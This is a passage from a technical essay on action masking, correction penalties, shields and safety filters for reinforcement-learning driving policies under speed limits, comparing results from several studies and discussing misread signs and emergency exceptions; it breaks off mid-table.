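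The clamp corresponds to the version of the game with zero penalty, where an invalid order fails. On the smallest map, that version averaged 30.25 points and took 36 per cent of training to reach 40. This is a poor result compared with the mask's, but most random orders were invalid even on that map.

A mask could save more training where the simulator lets the car break the limit, as in the earlier example of an untrained car that made two fifths of its decisions at illegal speeds. But the car may also learn about lane changes and gaps while speeding, and the more it learns that way, the smaller the saving would be.

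### How learning can suppress a useful action

Leaving invalid actions available may cause problems besides wasted attempts. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) show in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* how a policy can learn to avoid an action before it reaches a state where the action is needed.

The paper's example is a corridor with a staircase at the far end. The action "descend" works only on the staircase, so every attempt in the corridor wastes a step, and training lowers the logit for "descend". Because the network uses the same weights everywhere, that logit also falls at the staircase before the policy has ever been there. When the policy arrives, it hardly ever selects "descend".

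Their theorem describes a softmax policy with n actions that are all equally likely at first. It assumes that each logit has the form

z_a(s) = φ(s) · w_a

where φ(s) is a list of numbers describing state s and w_a is the list of weights for action a. Let s* be a state that the policy has not yet visited and where a is valid. The theorem needs two conditions to hold until the policy reaches s*:

- In every state visited so far, a is invalid and its Q-value is lower than that of the best valid action by some positive gap.
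- The features of s* overlap with those of the visited states, so that an update that lowers the logit there also lowers it at s*.

The proof starts from the advantage A(s, a), which is the Q-value of an action minus the policy's average Q-value in that state. A policy-gradient update changes the action's logit in proportion to its probability times its advantage. The gap makes the advantage negative, so the logit falls in the visited states, and the overlap carries the fall over to s*. At update τ, the logit at s* drops by

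κ_τ = η φ(s*) · E[π(a|s) |A(s, a)| φ(s)]

where η is the learning rate, π(a|s) is the action's current probability, and E averages over the states the policy visits.

Softmax updates of this kind change the logits of all the actions by amounts that add up to zero. If some logits fall, others must rise, so the sum of their exponentials cannot drop below its starting level. After T updates, the probability of a at s* is therefore at most

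π_T(a|s*) ≤ e^(−K) / n

where K is the sum of all the drops κ_τ. With five actions and K equal to 3, the probability has fallen from 20 per cent to at most 1 per cent.

Zabounidis and colleagues call this exponential suppression, but the bound decays exponentially in K, not directly in the number of updates. Each drop is proportional to the action's remaining probability in the visited states, so the drops shrink as training continues. If all the states had identical features and the disadvantage stayed constant, K would grow no faster than the logarithm of the number of updates. The bound would then fall roughly in inverse proportion to the number of updates, which is slower than exponential decay but can still make a necessary action very rare.

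The effect was large in Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, usually only five to eight of them valid. Without a mask, the probability of choosing "descend" at a staircase fell from about 2.3 per cent to below 0.01 per cent within 50 million frames. It stayed below 1 per cent for more than 100 million frames, a tenth of the training run. With a mask, it stayed between roughly 50 and 100 per cent.

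Yet most unmasked policies eventually recovered. The table gives the final scores for three kinds of network in Craftax and in Craftax-Classic, a smaller version of the game. The recurrent network and the hybrid have a memory of earlier observations.

| Network | Craftax, masked | Craftax, unmasked | Classic, masked | Classic, unmasked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 30.4 | 26.9 | 19.3 | 19.2 |
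| Recurrent | 38.3 | 36.7 | 20.4 | 19.8 |
| Hybrid | 45.6 | 43.9 | 18.9 | 19.2 |

The mask improved the final Craftax score by 4 to 13 per cent. In Classic it made little difference, and the hybrid network did slightly better without it. The mask sped up learning in a simpler game, MiniHack Corridor-5, where the policy has to open doors and reach a staircase. The hybrid ended with a return of 1.0, the reward for reaching the staircase, with or without the mask. It needed 63 per cent of its training frames to reach that return with the mask and 84 per cent without it.

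Designers often add an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping the action probabilities spread out. The bonus keeps each probability above zero, and Zabounidis and colleagues give the guaranteed minimum as e^(−r/(β(1 − γ))), where r is the largest reward per step, β is the weight of the bonus and γ is the discount factor. With r at 1, β at 0.01 and γ at 0.99, the minimum is e^(−10,000), which is too small to offer any practical protection.

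### Whether the highway meets those conditions

Invalid actions in Craftax carry no penalty. They do nothing, like "faster" under highway-env's clamp. But doing nothing is rarely the best move in a survival game, whereas it often is on an open road.

When a car is driving at 30 m/s in the right-hand lane of an empty highway and γ is 0.8, "hold" is worth 5 points. "Faster" and "lane right" are also worth 5, because the clamp turns "faster" into "hold" and there is no lane to the right. If the car returns to its old speed and lane one decision later, "slower" is worth about 4.87 and "lane left" about 4.97.

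There is no gap here between "faster" and the best valid action, so the theorem does not apply. "Faster" is about 0.03 points better than the average of the five actions, so a policy-gradient update would slightly raise its logit rather than suppress it. If a slow lorry blocks the lane, "slower" becomes the best action and a gap appears, but training then discourages "hold" just as much as "faster".

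Unlike the clamp, a penalty creates a difference in reward between choosing "faster" at the limit and holding speed. Suppose the limit is 25 m/s, the simulator allows 30, and the penalty for speeding is 0.3 points a second before rescaling. If the car picks "faster" at 25 m/s and slows down again a second later, it gains 0.2 points for speed and loses 0.3 in penalties, leaving it 0.1 points below what it would have earned by holding its speed. Training then lowers the logit for "faster" at 25 m/s, and some of that change carries over to 20 m/s because the network's observations at the two speeds are similar.

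However, the car is unlikely to reach 20 m/s without having driven at that speed before. An untrained car visits all the set-points often, and a trained one slows down whenever it catches up with a lorry. Each time, accelerating back to 25 m/s earns an extra 0.2 points a second, which raises the logit again. The theorem covers only the period before the car first visits a state where the action is valid, and on this highway that period lasts a few seconds.

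Suppression could still matter if training began with many hours of free-flowing traffic at the limit and introduced traffic jams only later. The policy might stay stopped after the lorry ahead had moved away, because it had nearly stopped picking "faster". A designer can check for this by recording how often the policy picks "faster" at low speeds during training, and can largely prevent it by starting runs at random speeds.

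The same arithmetic applies to any action that is usually bad, whether or not a rule forbids it. An emergency stop is a mistake at almost every moment of motorway driving, so training lowers its logit too. A speed mask does not prevent this, because emergency braking is always within the speed limit. The theorem covers only softmax policies, so it does not apply to a DQN, which has no action probabilities to suppress.

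### Charging for corrections

The tie between "faster" and "hold" is a consequence of how the clamp records the policy's mistakes. Krasowski and colleagues tested other ways of doing this in their benchmark of provably safe methods. If the policy picks "faster" at the limit and a checker substitutes "hold", the program can learn from any of these records:

- "Faster", with the reward that "hold" earned, as under the clamp.
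- "Faster", with that reward minus a penalty for the correction.
- "Hold", with the reward it earned.
- Both the penalised "faster" and the "hold" that replaced it.

They tested masking, projection and replacement with a random safe action on two standard control problems: balancing a pendulum upright, and keeping a simulated drone in position despite random disturbances. They trained five algorithms ten times each and gave every method the same set of safe states.

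All three methods kept the systems safe throughout. In the drone task, replacement earned the highest average reward. Penalizing each correction raised the reward for both replacement and projection above the average for policies with no safety mechanism. It also lowered the intervention rate, so the policies had learned to propose fewer unsafe actions.

Recording only the substituted action helped projection but harmed replacement, especially with PPO. PPO assumes that the policy itself chose the actions in its data, but a random substitute may be an action the policy would hardly ever have picked.

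On the highway, a very small correction penalty would break the tie. In the example at 30 m/s, any penalty above about 0.04 points would turn the advantage of "faster" from positive to negative. Each attempt to accelerate would then make the next one less likely, without the car exceeding its set-point. The penalty does not have to be tuned against the benefits of speeding, because the clamp prevents the car from gaining them.

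The benchmark is weaker evidence against a speed mask than the ranking suggests. Three of the five algorithms used continuous actions, and masking for continuous actions required the safe range to have the same centre as the full range. Krasowski and colleagues report that this form of masking worked well on the pendulum but gave mixed results on the drone. They say masking performs well with discrete actions, which a car choosing between "faster", "slower" and "hold" would use.

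They did not combine masking with a correction penalty, because a masked policy never proposes an unsafe action that would need correcting. They suggest telling the policy how much the mask has reduced its choices, which might give it information similar to what the penalty provides. Until someone tests this, the benchmark supports adding a correction penalty to a clamp more clearly than replacing a mask with a clamp.

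The policies with a safety mechanism learned at a similar speed to those without one, or faster, and performed better at the start. Krasowski and colleagues add that unprotected policies may sometimes learn more about how the system behaves, because they can experience unsafe actions. For example, an unprotected driving policy could learn how long a car takes to stop from 35 m/s, while a mask that limits speed to 30 m/s would prevent the policy from learning this.

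### Comparisons in driving

Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving*, tested whether blocking actions helps a simulated car in CARLA. Their policy chose one of 11 steering positions and one of two throttle settings, giving it 22 possible actions.

The dynamic mask allowed only steering positions within two steps of the current one, which left at most 10 of the 22 actions. Another version let the policy choose a change in steering, from two steps left to two steps right, instead of a position. A fixed version kept only the five central steering positions. The table shows how many training steps each took to reach 60 per cent of the best average reward that any method achieved, and how many of its 55 test runs reached the goal.

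| Actions available | Training steps | Successful test runs |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in steering | 1,024,000 | 43 |
| Five fixed positions | 1,409,024 | 35 |
| All 11 positions, no mask | 1,884,160 | 35 |
| 11 positions with dynamic mask | 2,752,512 | 35 |

The mask made training 46 per cent slower and left the total number of successful runs unchanged. On straight routes, the masked policy reached the goal every time and the unmasked one half the time, but on routes with one turn, the masked policy succeeded in 25 per cent of runs and the unmasked one in 75 per cent. The masked car stayed closer to the centre of its lane on most routes.

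These differences are hard to interpret because the tests used only 11 routes. Each policy drove every route five times and always took its most probable action, so the repeated runs were probably very similar. The step counts were also published without the spread between training runs, so chance could account for part of the 46 per cent.

The version with steering changes is the most useful comparison for a speed mask. It allowed almost the same steering at each moment as the dynamic mask but trained in less than half the time, so how the actions were defined seems to have mattered more than the blocking. A command such as "steer slightly further left" has a similar effect at any steering position, just as "faster" has a similar effect at 20 and 25 m/s. That version also used a mask at the ends of the steering range, much as a speed mask removes "faster" at the top of the speed range. Delavari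 and colleagues did not test the version without its mask, so the mask's contribution is unknown.

None of Delavari and colleagues' masks restricted speed. They used the reward to limit it instead, giving the car 10 points at each step for driving between 1 and 25 km/h and subtracting 2 points for every km/h above 25. Exceeding the limit by 1 km/h changed the speed reward from 10 points to −2. They give no figures for how often their cars sped.

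An intersection policy by Guo, He and Ji (2024) uses masks to enforce speed limits and ban illegal turns. It learned within a few hundred runs and beat several other methods on reward, success and average speed. But the policy also had a new component that picks out the most important nearby vehicles, so the mask may account for only part of these results.

The strongest driving result in favour of blocking comes from motor racing. Wang, Yuan and Sun (2024), in *Learning Autonomous Race Driving with Action Mapping Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated electric car to lap a track without exceeding its tyres' grip. One version subtracted 100 points for exceeding the grip limit. The other used action mapping, in which a program scaled down any combination of throttle, braking and steering that exceeded the limit, keeping the direction of the combined command, until it was within the limit.

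The program found the longest safe command in a lookup table calculated in advance for 200 speeds, 200 steering angles and 200 directions. Wang and colleagues trained each version ten times with two algorithms, PPO and TD3, which is designed for continuous actions. The violations in the results table are the average number of runs that ended because the car exceeded the grip limit.

| Algorithm | Best lap, penalty | Best lap, mapping | Violations, penalty | Violations, mapping |
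|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 47.28 s | 36.94 s | 252 | 0 |
| PPO | 39.67 s | 37.76 s | 304 | 0 |

With TD3, mapping cut the best lap time by 22 per cent. TD3 with mapping completed at least two laps without a fault in 90 per cent of test runs, while every other version did so in fewer than half. The penalised policy braked too much in corners, whereas the mapped one could drive right up to the limit without crossing it. On a harder track, TD3 with a penalty never completed a lap, but TD3 with mapping completed one in 64.16 seconds.

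Wang and colleagues also tried a safety layer that used a learned approximation of the grip limit. It only roughly halved the violations, because the approximation was inaccurate. Blocking therefore worked best when the program had a good model of the limit. A speed limit is much easier to model than tyre grip, as long as the car knows the current limit.

Mapping increased training time per step by about 33 per cent with TD3 and 41 per cent with PPO. It also let the designers adjust a trained policy without retraining. When they lowered the grip limit in the program from 1.15 to 1.0 times the force of gravity, the car stayed within the new limit, although it no longer drove the fastest possible lap. A speed mask's limit can also be lowered this way.

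However, a racing car has much more to gain from driving at the edge of what is allowed than a car under a legal speed limit does. A policy that always stayed 1 m/s below a limit of 30 m/s would add only about 3 per cent to its journey time. The racing car's limit is hard to learn from penalties because it shifts with every change of speed and steering, whereas a legal speed limit is one number that the policy can observe. Action mapping is also closer to clipping than to removing "faster" from a list of actions.

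Other driving comparisons had mixed results. Krasowski and colleagues cite a 2021 study of cruise control by Brosowsky and others, in which masking learned slightly faster than projection. They also cite a 2022 study by a different Wang, in which a policy with a discrete mask reached its goal less often than one with continuous projection. The masked policy had only three actions, so coarse control may explain the difference. In Krasowski, Wang and Althoff's lane-changing experiment, the shielded policies learned in a third as many steps but reached fewer of their goals.

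None of these studies compares the same car trained with and without a speed mask, with all else equal. Hu and colleagues came close in *Interaction-aware Decision Making with Adaptive Strategies under Merging Scenarios*, where they used a mask for the road's speed limit, but they applied it to every method they compared. How much a speed mask helps a driving policy learn is therefore still unmeasured.

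The experiment would take little compute in highway-env. A researcher could train one group of policies with the clamp alone, one with the clamp and a small correction penalty, and one with the mask. A fourth group could use the clamp but explore with the masked group's mix of actions, to separate the effect of blocking from that of extra braking. All four groups should drive in the same test traffic with the same limit, over enough training runs to show how much the results vary by chance.

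### Keeping the rule after training

A mask can be worth adding even if it does not help learning. MARVEL's designers added one to their highway-sign system because penalties during training could not guarantee that the system would follow its rule. *Elements of Effective Deep Reinforcement Learning towards Tactical Driving Decision Making*, from Horizon Robotics, also applies its mask at inference, when the trained policy is driving. In both systems, the mask corrects a policy that has already learned from reward, so neither shows that masking speeds up training.

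The game results illustrate why a well-trained policy may still need blocking. On the smallest map, policies trained with the best penalty selected an invalid unit about 0.02 times per game. If each game lasted the full 200 steps, that is one mistake in 10,000 decisions. A highway with 30 speed limit signs, each updated once a minute, requires 43,200 decisions a day, so the same error rate would produce about four violations daily.

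Longer training may not remove the remaining errors. In Krasowski and colleagues' benchmark, policies without a safety mechanism still broke the rules after their rewards had stopped improving. A policy trained with a penalty and then given a mask should need few corrections, and the intervention rate measures how often the mask corrects it. If that rate rises on a new road, the policy may be meeting situations its training did not cover.

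## What the policy knows when the mask is missing or wrong

An operator can measure the intervention rate only while the mask is running, and a user can leave the mask out by mistake. SB3-Contrib's *Maskable PPO*, the documentation for a masked version of PPO, explains that the software can fetch the mask automatically during training. After training, the user has to pass in the mask with every request for an action. If the user forgets it, the program still runs, but the policy chooses from all actions.

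At the speed limit, that choice depends on the logit for "faster", which training never tested there. A blocked action gets no gradient, so the network only generalises this logit from lower speeds, where accelerating usually increases reward. On an empty highway-env road, a car at 25 m/s that waits a second before accelerating to 30 m/s loses about 0.13 points. The network therefore learns to rank "faster" above "hold" at 25 m/s, and nothing in training reverses that ranking at 30 m/s.

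Zabounidis and colleagues measured this kind of generalisation in the survival game Craftax. Their policy, trained with a mask, gave "descend" a probability of roughly 30 to 50 per cent before masking in states where the action was invalid. The network's internal features were also very similar whether or not the action was valid, with a correlation of about 0.8. The mask already blocked the action when it was invalid, so training did not require the network to represent whether it was valid.

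### Switching off the highway car's mask

If a designer trains the highway car with a mask and then switches the mask off but leaves highway-env's clamp in place, the car still cannot go faster than 30 m/s.

However, the car may brake less often. In the earlier example, where "faster" has a logit of 2 and every other action has a logit of 1, removing the mask gives "faster" a 40 per cent chance at the limit and cuts the chance of "slower" from 25 to 15 per cent. This could matter behind a slow lorry, although the car will have learned at 25 m/s not to accelerate towards one, and that lesson should generalise too.

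Suppose the designer puts the same policy in a car with an extra set-point of 35 m/s. With those logits, the car breaks the 30 m/s limit after 2.5 seconds on average. If the policy always takes its most probable action, the car starts to speed at the first decision. It may not slow down again, because speeds near 35 m/s never occurred in training and the policy's choices there are unreliable.

### Removing a mask or shield after training

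Huang and Ontañón trained game policies with a mask, then tested them without it. The table shows the average score and how often the policy tried to command an invalid unit, in games of at most 200 steps.

| Map | Score with mask | Score without mask | Invalid choices per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40 | 33.5 | 81 |
| 10×10 | 40 | 25.9 | 137 |
| 16×16 | 40 | 17.3 | 166 |
| 24×24 | 40 | 17.4 | 151 |

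On the largest map, about three quarters of the policy's choices were invalid, but it still harvested some resources. Huang and Ontañón point out that it did much better than policies trained with a penalty, which is true on the three larger maps but not on the smallest, where the best penalised policy scored 40.

Of the four maps, the smallest is most like highway driving, because valid actions are easiest to find there. An invalid order in the game wastes only one step, but a single "faster" at the limit raises the car's set-point until the policy lowers it.

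*Exploring the Use of Invalid Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Liang and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test with twice as much training and got a worse result. When the mask was removed, policies trained with ordinary masking worked only slightly on the smallest map and earned no reward on the others. Ordinary masking doesn't control the scores of blocked actions, so how much useful behaviour survives may vary between training runs.

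They also tested two training methods that change those scores. One is naive masking, which leaves the mask out of the updates, so that a successful choice also lowers the logits of invalid actions. Hou and colleagues prove that the naive update combines two objectives, raising the masked policy's reward and changing the probability of invalid actions. Policies trained this way still scored about 30 without the mask.

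Their other method did even better. It treats the masked and unmasked policies as separate, and trains the unmasked policy on actions chosen by the masked one. For each chosen action, PPO divides the unmasked probability by the masked probability. In the earlier example of four equally likely actions, one of them invalid, these are 25 and 33 per cent for each valid action, a ratio of 0.75. If PPO limits changes in the ratio to 0.2 either way, it ignores bad results that would push the ratio further below 0.8, but it still learns from good results, which make valid actions more likely and the invalid one less likely.

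Removing a shield can cause the same problem. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, trained policies in six small grid worlds that they could see only in part. In two versions of the experiment, they removed the shield after 1,000 of the 5,000 training runs, either all at once or by applying it less and less often. A run could contain at most one violation.

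| Shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| Never used | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Removed gradually | 27 | 5 |
| Kept | 0 | 0 |

Gradual removal worked far better because the policy kept learning from the consequences of a few unsafe actions at a time, while the shield still blocked most of them. Gradual removal requires a reward that punishes the violation. With highway-env's default reward, a car that could reach 30 m/s would learn to speed as a designer gradually removed a 25 m/s mask.

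### Relying on the correction

A filter that corrects unsafe actions can leave a policy worse than one that never had a filter. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) showed this in *CBF-RL* with a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting walls or obstacles. Their filter uses a control barrier function h, which is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary. The filter lets h shrink no faster than αh, where α is a constant, so the robot has to slow its approach as it nears the boundary.

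For a speed limit L, h would be L − v, where v is the car's speed, and the rule would cap the acceleration a:

a ≤ α(L − v)

With α at 1 per second, this caps acceleration at 2 m/s² for a car at 28 m/s under a 30 m/s limit, the same cap that clipping gave in the earlier example.

Yang and colleagues trained policies with the filter, with a penalty for proposing actions it would reject, with both, or with neither. The table shows how often they reached the goal in 1,000 random test environments.

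| Training | Tested with filter | Tested without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

A likely reason for the 38.7 per cent is that heading straight for the goal worked well in training, since the filter steered the robot around obstacles. The ordinary reward gave up to 20 points a step for progress and subtracted only 1 for a collision, and the robot rarely collided with the filter on.

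The policy learned nearly all of its obstacle avoidance from the penalty. When tested without a filter, the policy trained with both the penalty and the filter did only 0.8 percentage points better than the one trained with the penalty alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance in 1,000 tests. The filter was still useful during training because it prevented collisions.

The opposite mismatch, adding a filter to a policy that trained without one, can also cause trouble. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) found that a small drone followed its course badly when they added a filter to such a policy. The policy can repeatedly try to exceed the limit and the filter can repeatedly correct it, which makes the movement jerky. Training with the filter and a penalty for corrections made the flight smoother. A car could likewise give its passengers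 an uncomfortable ride if its policy kept trying to accelerate at the speed limit and the filter responded by braking.

### Training the network to predict valid actions

Zabounidis and colleagues have a remedy that keeps the mask during training. They add a small output to the network for each action, which estimates the probability that the action is valid:

p(s, a) = σ(h_a(φ(s)))

Here φ(s) is the network's internal description of state s, h_a is a linear formula for action a, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. During training, the true mask supplies the correct answers. If the true mask is missing later, the program blocks every action whose estimated probability is 0.5 or less.

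Errors do not all matter equally, so training gives more weight to those that would change the policy's behaviour most. For a car that strongly favours "faster", wrongly allowing it at the limit matters more than wrongly blocking a lane change the car would never make. A simpler method that did not weight errors in this way scored only 21.2 with predicted masks in Craftax, compared with 43.2 for the weighted one. Both figures are for the hybrid network. The full comparison is:

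| Network | Ordinary mask, then removed | Predictor, true mask | Predictor, predicted mask | Never masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 30.4, then −0.9 | 28.7 | 28.6 | 26.9 |
| Recurrent | 38.3, then −0.9 | 38.1 | 36.4 | 36.7 |
| Hybrid | 45.6, then −0.9 | 48.8 | 43.2 | 43.9 |

Without the true mask, ordinary masked policies lost everything they had gained. Each lost point of health lowers the score by 0.1, so a character that loses nine points of health and achieves nothing scores −0.9.

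Zabounidis and colleagues report that using predicted masks lowered the score by 2 per cent, but they compare 43.2, the score with predicted masks, with 43.9, the score of a policy trained without any mask. The policy trained with masks scored 48.8 when given true masks, so replacing them with predictions lowered its score by about 11 per cent. The predictor prevented the collapse, but the policy did no better than one trained without a mask.

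If the internal description in a car's network had 256 numbers, the five extra linear outputs would add only 1,285 weights. The predictor was about 99 per cent accurate in Craftax. In a car that stayed at the limit and made one decision a second, a predictor with a 1 per cent error rate would wrongly allow "faster" about 36 times an hour.

Learning to predict which actions are valid also doesn't directly train the policy's own logit for "faster" at the limit, although it can lower that logit by changing the shared features. The predicted mask has to block the action, so switching it off as well could let the policy choose "faster" at the limit again.

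### When the car has the wrong limit

A working mask can still enforce the wrong speed limit. Kia's *Limitations of Intelligent Speed Limit Assist* lists dirt, fog, signs between the main road and an exit, and signs attached to other vehicles among the causes of misread signs. OKDIARIO's *Why does the speed limit recognition in your car keep getting it wrong* notes that maps can go out of date and that a temporary sign at roadworks can contradict the stored limit.

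Recent cars often make such errors. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, tested three recent cars over about 4,500 miles, and Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* reported the results in June 2026.

| Car | Correct by distance | Correct at changes of limit |
|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| BMW i5 | 98.4% | 90.3% |

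According to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*, the European approval test requires a car to recognise the correct limit for at least 90 per cent of a 250-mile route. Measuring by distance can hide errors at the moments when the limit matters most. A car that recognised every new limit 200 metres late, on a road where the limit changed every 4 km, would still meet this requirement because it would be correct for 95 per cent of the distance.

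On a trip with 20 changes of limit, even the BMW would get about two wrong on average. If its errors were independent, it would complete about one such trip in eight without a mistake. These systems mainly inform human drivers, so the figures don't show how well a self-driving car with more sensors would do, but some cars do use the detected limit to control their speed. Thatcham also found cars displaying limits that do not exist in the United Kingdom, such as 5 and 100 mph. FleetPoint's *Thatcham Research Calls for ISA Testing Reform* describes the risk of sudden braking or acceleration when such a reading reaches the cruise control. A program can easily reject limits that don't exist, but a wrong limit that is plausible is harder to catch.

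Suppose the car is travelling at 30 m/s, and its software has either missed a 20 m/s limit at roadworks or read a 20 m/s sign meant for an exit road. The methods respond differently:

| Method | Limit is 20, car has 30 | Limit is 30, car has 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Mask that removes only "faster" | allows 30 m/s | lets the car hold 30 m/s |
| Mask that requires a lawful set-point | allows 30 m/s | leaves only "slower" |
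| Policy trained with a penalty | probably drives at 30 m/s | probably slows down |
| Shield | allows 30 m/s | has no safe action, so it uses its fallback |

None of the methods detects a speed limit that is missing from its information. The shield's proof still holds, but for a road with a limit of 30 m/s. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) warns that a shielded policy may break its specification if the model does not match the real world. A penalty-trained or masked policy might slow down for cones and narrow lanes if it had learned to associate them with collisions, but it would be responding to the hazard rather than the limit.

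When the detected limit is too low, the stricter methods can cause more trouble. A mask that leaves only the "slower" action makes highway-env's controller brake at about 8.3 m/s² at first, which could surprise a driver following close behind. A shield whose fallback braked at 2 m/s² would slow the car more gently. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) notes that an inaccurate shield can discard the best action even when that action is safe.

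A designer could prepare a penalty-trained policy for such errors by showing it the wrong limit in some training runs while penalising it according to the true one. But the policy would then learn to risk breaking the limit whenever the average penalty was smaller than the extra reward for driving faster. In highway-env, driving at 30 m/s earns 0.4 points a second more than driving at 20, before rescaling, so a penalty of 0.5 points a second prevents speeding when the limit is certainly 20. If there is only a 10 per cent chance that the limit is 20, the average penalty falls to 0.05 and the policy drives at 30. The penalty would have to exceed 4 points a second to make it slow down.

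A shield can treat uncertainty more strictly. Carr and colleagues' shield tracks every state consistent with the policy's observations and allows only actions that are safe in all of them. If a car's map gave a limit of 30 m/s and its camera read 20, such a shield would treat both limits as possible and obey the lower one. Suppose each source is too high 5 per cent of the time and too low another 5 per cent, independently of the other. The lower reading would then be too high only 0.25 per cent of the time, but too low nearly 10 per cent. Compared with using a single source, the car would speed less often but slow down unnecessarily about twice as often.

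A test in Belgium shows that a system can detect a sign and still drive too fast. The Straits Times' *Tesla’s supervised self-driving system often misreads speed limits, Belgian safety group finds* (2026) describes about 400 km of driving by Johanna.be, which campaigns for pedestrian and cyclist safety. Tesla's Full Self-Driving system displayed the 30 km/h signs it recognised beside the road, but often gave the limit as 50 km/h. It exceeded the limit on most of the 30 km/h stretches tested, where it averaged 44 km/h. The wrong limit may explain the speeding, but the system may also have been matching the surrounding traffic, as Tesla says its cars do.

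### If the limiter is always installed

An engineer can argue that a policy doesn't need to learn a limit that the car will always enforce. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that if a filter prevents every violation and restricts the policy no more than necessary, a policy trained inside it can eventually perform as well as one trained with the safety rules in mind. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also see no problem with a policy depending on a filter that stays on. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), a paper on robot policies, goes further and treats using the same filter in training and deployment as critical, because the policy learns to work with it and avoid unnecessary corrections.

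The proof assumes a perfect filter, but a car's speed limiter may be inaccurate or switched off. Schwarzer explains in *Traffic sign recognition and ISA* that drivers of ordinary cars can turn off the speed warning, although it must come back on each time the car starts. A manufacturer could make a self-driving car's mask impossible to switch off, which would remove much of the reason to teach the policy the limit. The remaining danger would be a wrong limit, and a policy that learned to obey the same faulty source would usually make the same mistake.

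A practical compromise is to keep the mask and also train the network to cope without it. The designer would add the current limit to the policy's observations, vary that limit between training runs, and train the network to predict which actions the mask allows. A small penalty for corrections would also help, but only if the program lets the policy propose "faster" at the limit and then corrects it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this general approach filter-aware learning and contrasts it with filtering alone, which can leave the policy reliant on the filter.

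A predictor that gets its limit from the same source as the mask can replace a missing mask but cannot detect a wrong one. A predictor that also received camera images might detect a roadworks sign missing from the map, and the car could slow down gently whenever the predictor and the mask disagreed. Zabounidis and colleagues tested their predictor only in games that describe the state in symbols, and they caution that images may give different results. Before relying on the predictor, a designer could run the finished policy in a simulator with both the mask and the clamp off, and count how often the car speeds when the policy is given the correct limit, an outdated limit or no limit.

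## Whether a speed limit should ever give way

Even with the correct limit, a working mask and a well-trained policy, a car can get into a situation where its designer would want it to exceed the limit. Suppose it is travelling at the 25 m/s limit with vehicles on both sides, and a van 20 metres behind is doing 30 m/s because its driver is looking at a phone. The van will hit the car in four seconds. If the car accelerates at 2 m/s², it matches the van's speed after 2.5 seconds, with almost 14 metres left between them. A mask that never allows more than 25 m/s prevents this escape.

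Engineers who want an absolute limit can reply that such cases are rare and that an absolute rule is easier to check, since anyone can do it with a record of the car's speed and a list of the limits. If the rule has an exception for emergencies, an investigator also has to find out what the sensors detected, and a false alarm about a van can make the car speed.

Engineers who want exceptions often have ordinary traffic in mind, where many drivers exceed the limit and a car that obeys it gets in their way. Letting the car keep up with traffic is a much larger exception than letting it escape the van, because it can last the whole trip. Escaping the van takes a few seconds and prevents a particular crash.

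### Writing an exception into the mask

A designer can write an exception to the speed limit into the mask instead of leaving it to the policy. The traffic-rule mask in *Interaction-aware Decision Making with Adaptive Strategies under Merging Scenarios* lets a merging car exceed its limit of 15 or 20 m/s within 100 metres of the merge point. The exception depends only on the car's lane and its distance from that point, so an inspector can still check the whole rule.

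The exception needs its own speed cap. Suppose a car enters the last 100 metres at 15 m/s and accelerates at 2 m/s² with no cap. It reaches 20 m/s after 44 metres and 25 m/s at the merge point, where it would break the main road's limit too. The natural cap is the limit of the road the car is joining. If the cap were higher, the car's limit would drop where the exception ends, and a car doing 25 m/s would have to start braking 56 metres before that point.

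The policy may also use the exception when it has no need to speed. In that simulator, discounting makes the reward for finishing worth more the sooner the car earns it, so the policy has a reason to speed even when the main road is empty. The designer could restrict the exception to cases where another vehicle would otherwise reach the merge point at the same time as the car, but the rule would then depend on a prediction and be harder to check.

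An exception can also depend on the type of vehicle. Niu and colleagues gave their simulated emergency vehicle a maximum speed of 40 m/s and the surrounding traffic a maximum of 20 m/s. In lighter traffic, their best method covered the 2 km test road in 62.5 seconds on average, compared with 100 seconds at a steady 20 m/s. When twice as many vehicles entered the road, the trip took 91.1 seconds. The higher maximum helped little when the vehicles ahead had no room to move aside.

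### How a minimum speed can cause a crash

A minimum speed needs exceptions far more urgently than a maximum does. Highway-env's lowest set-point is 20 m/s. If a car at that speed is 50 metres behind a vehicle doing 15 m/s and cannot change lanes, then whatever the policy has learned, the gap shrinks by 5 metres every second and the two collide after ten seconds.

If the car could brake at 2 m/s², it would need only 6.25 metres of that gap to match the other vehicle's speed, so it could wait almost nine seconds before braking. Because the minimum speed prevents this, a crash that would be easy to avoid becomes certain. Unlike a maximum speed, a minimum speed blocks braking, which is the usual way to avoid a crash. No shield can guarantee both a minimum speed and a safe gap behind a slower vehicle in a single lane.

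California's Vehicle Code forbids driving so slowly that it impedes normal traffic, unless the lower speed is necessary for safety or to comply with the law. Keeping to the speed limit in faster traffic is therefore a defence against a charge of obstruction.

If a minimum speed is meant only to keep the policy from learning to stand still, the designer can reward progress instead, so the car can still brake. If the car must have a minimum set-point, a separate distance-keeping controller should be able to go below it, as the Intelligent Driver Model did in Bouton and colleagues' merging car. Removing the mask alone would not help in highway-env, because "slower" would still have no effect at 20 m/s due to the clamp.

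### When the masks leave no action

Several masks can block every action between them, even if each is sensible on its own. This could happen when the car is in the middle lane at its minimum speed of 20 m/s, close behind a vehicle moving at 15 m/s, with other cars alongside on both sides.

| Action | Speed mask | Distance mask | Lane mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower | blocks | allows | allows |
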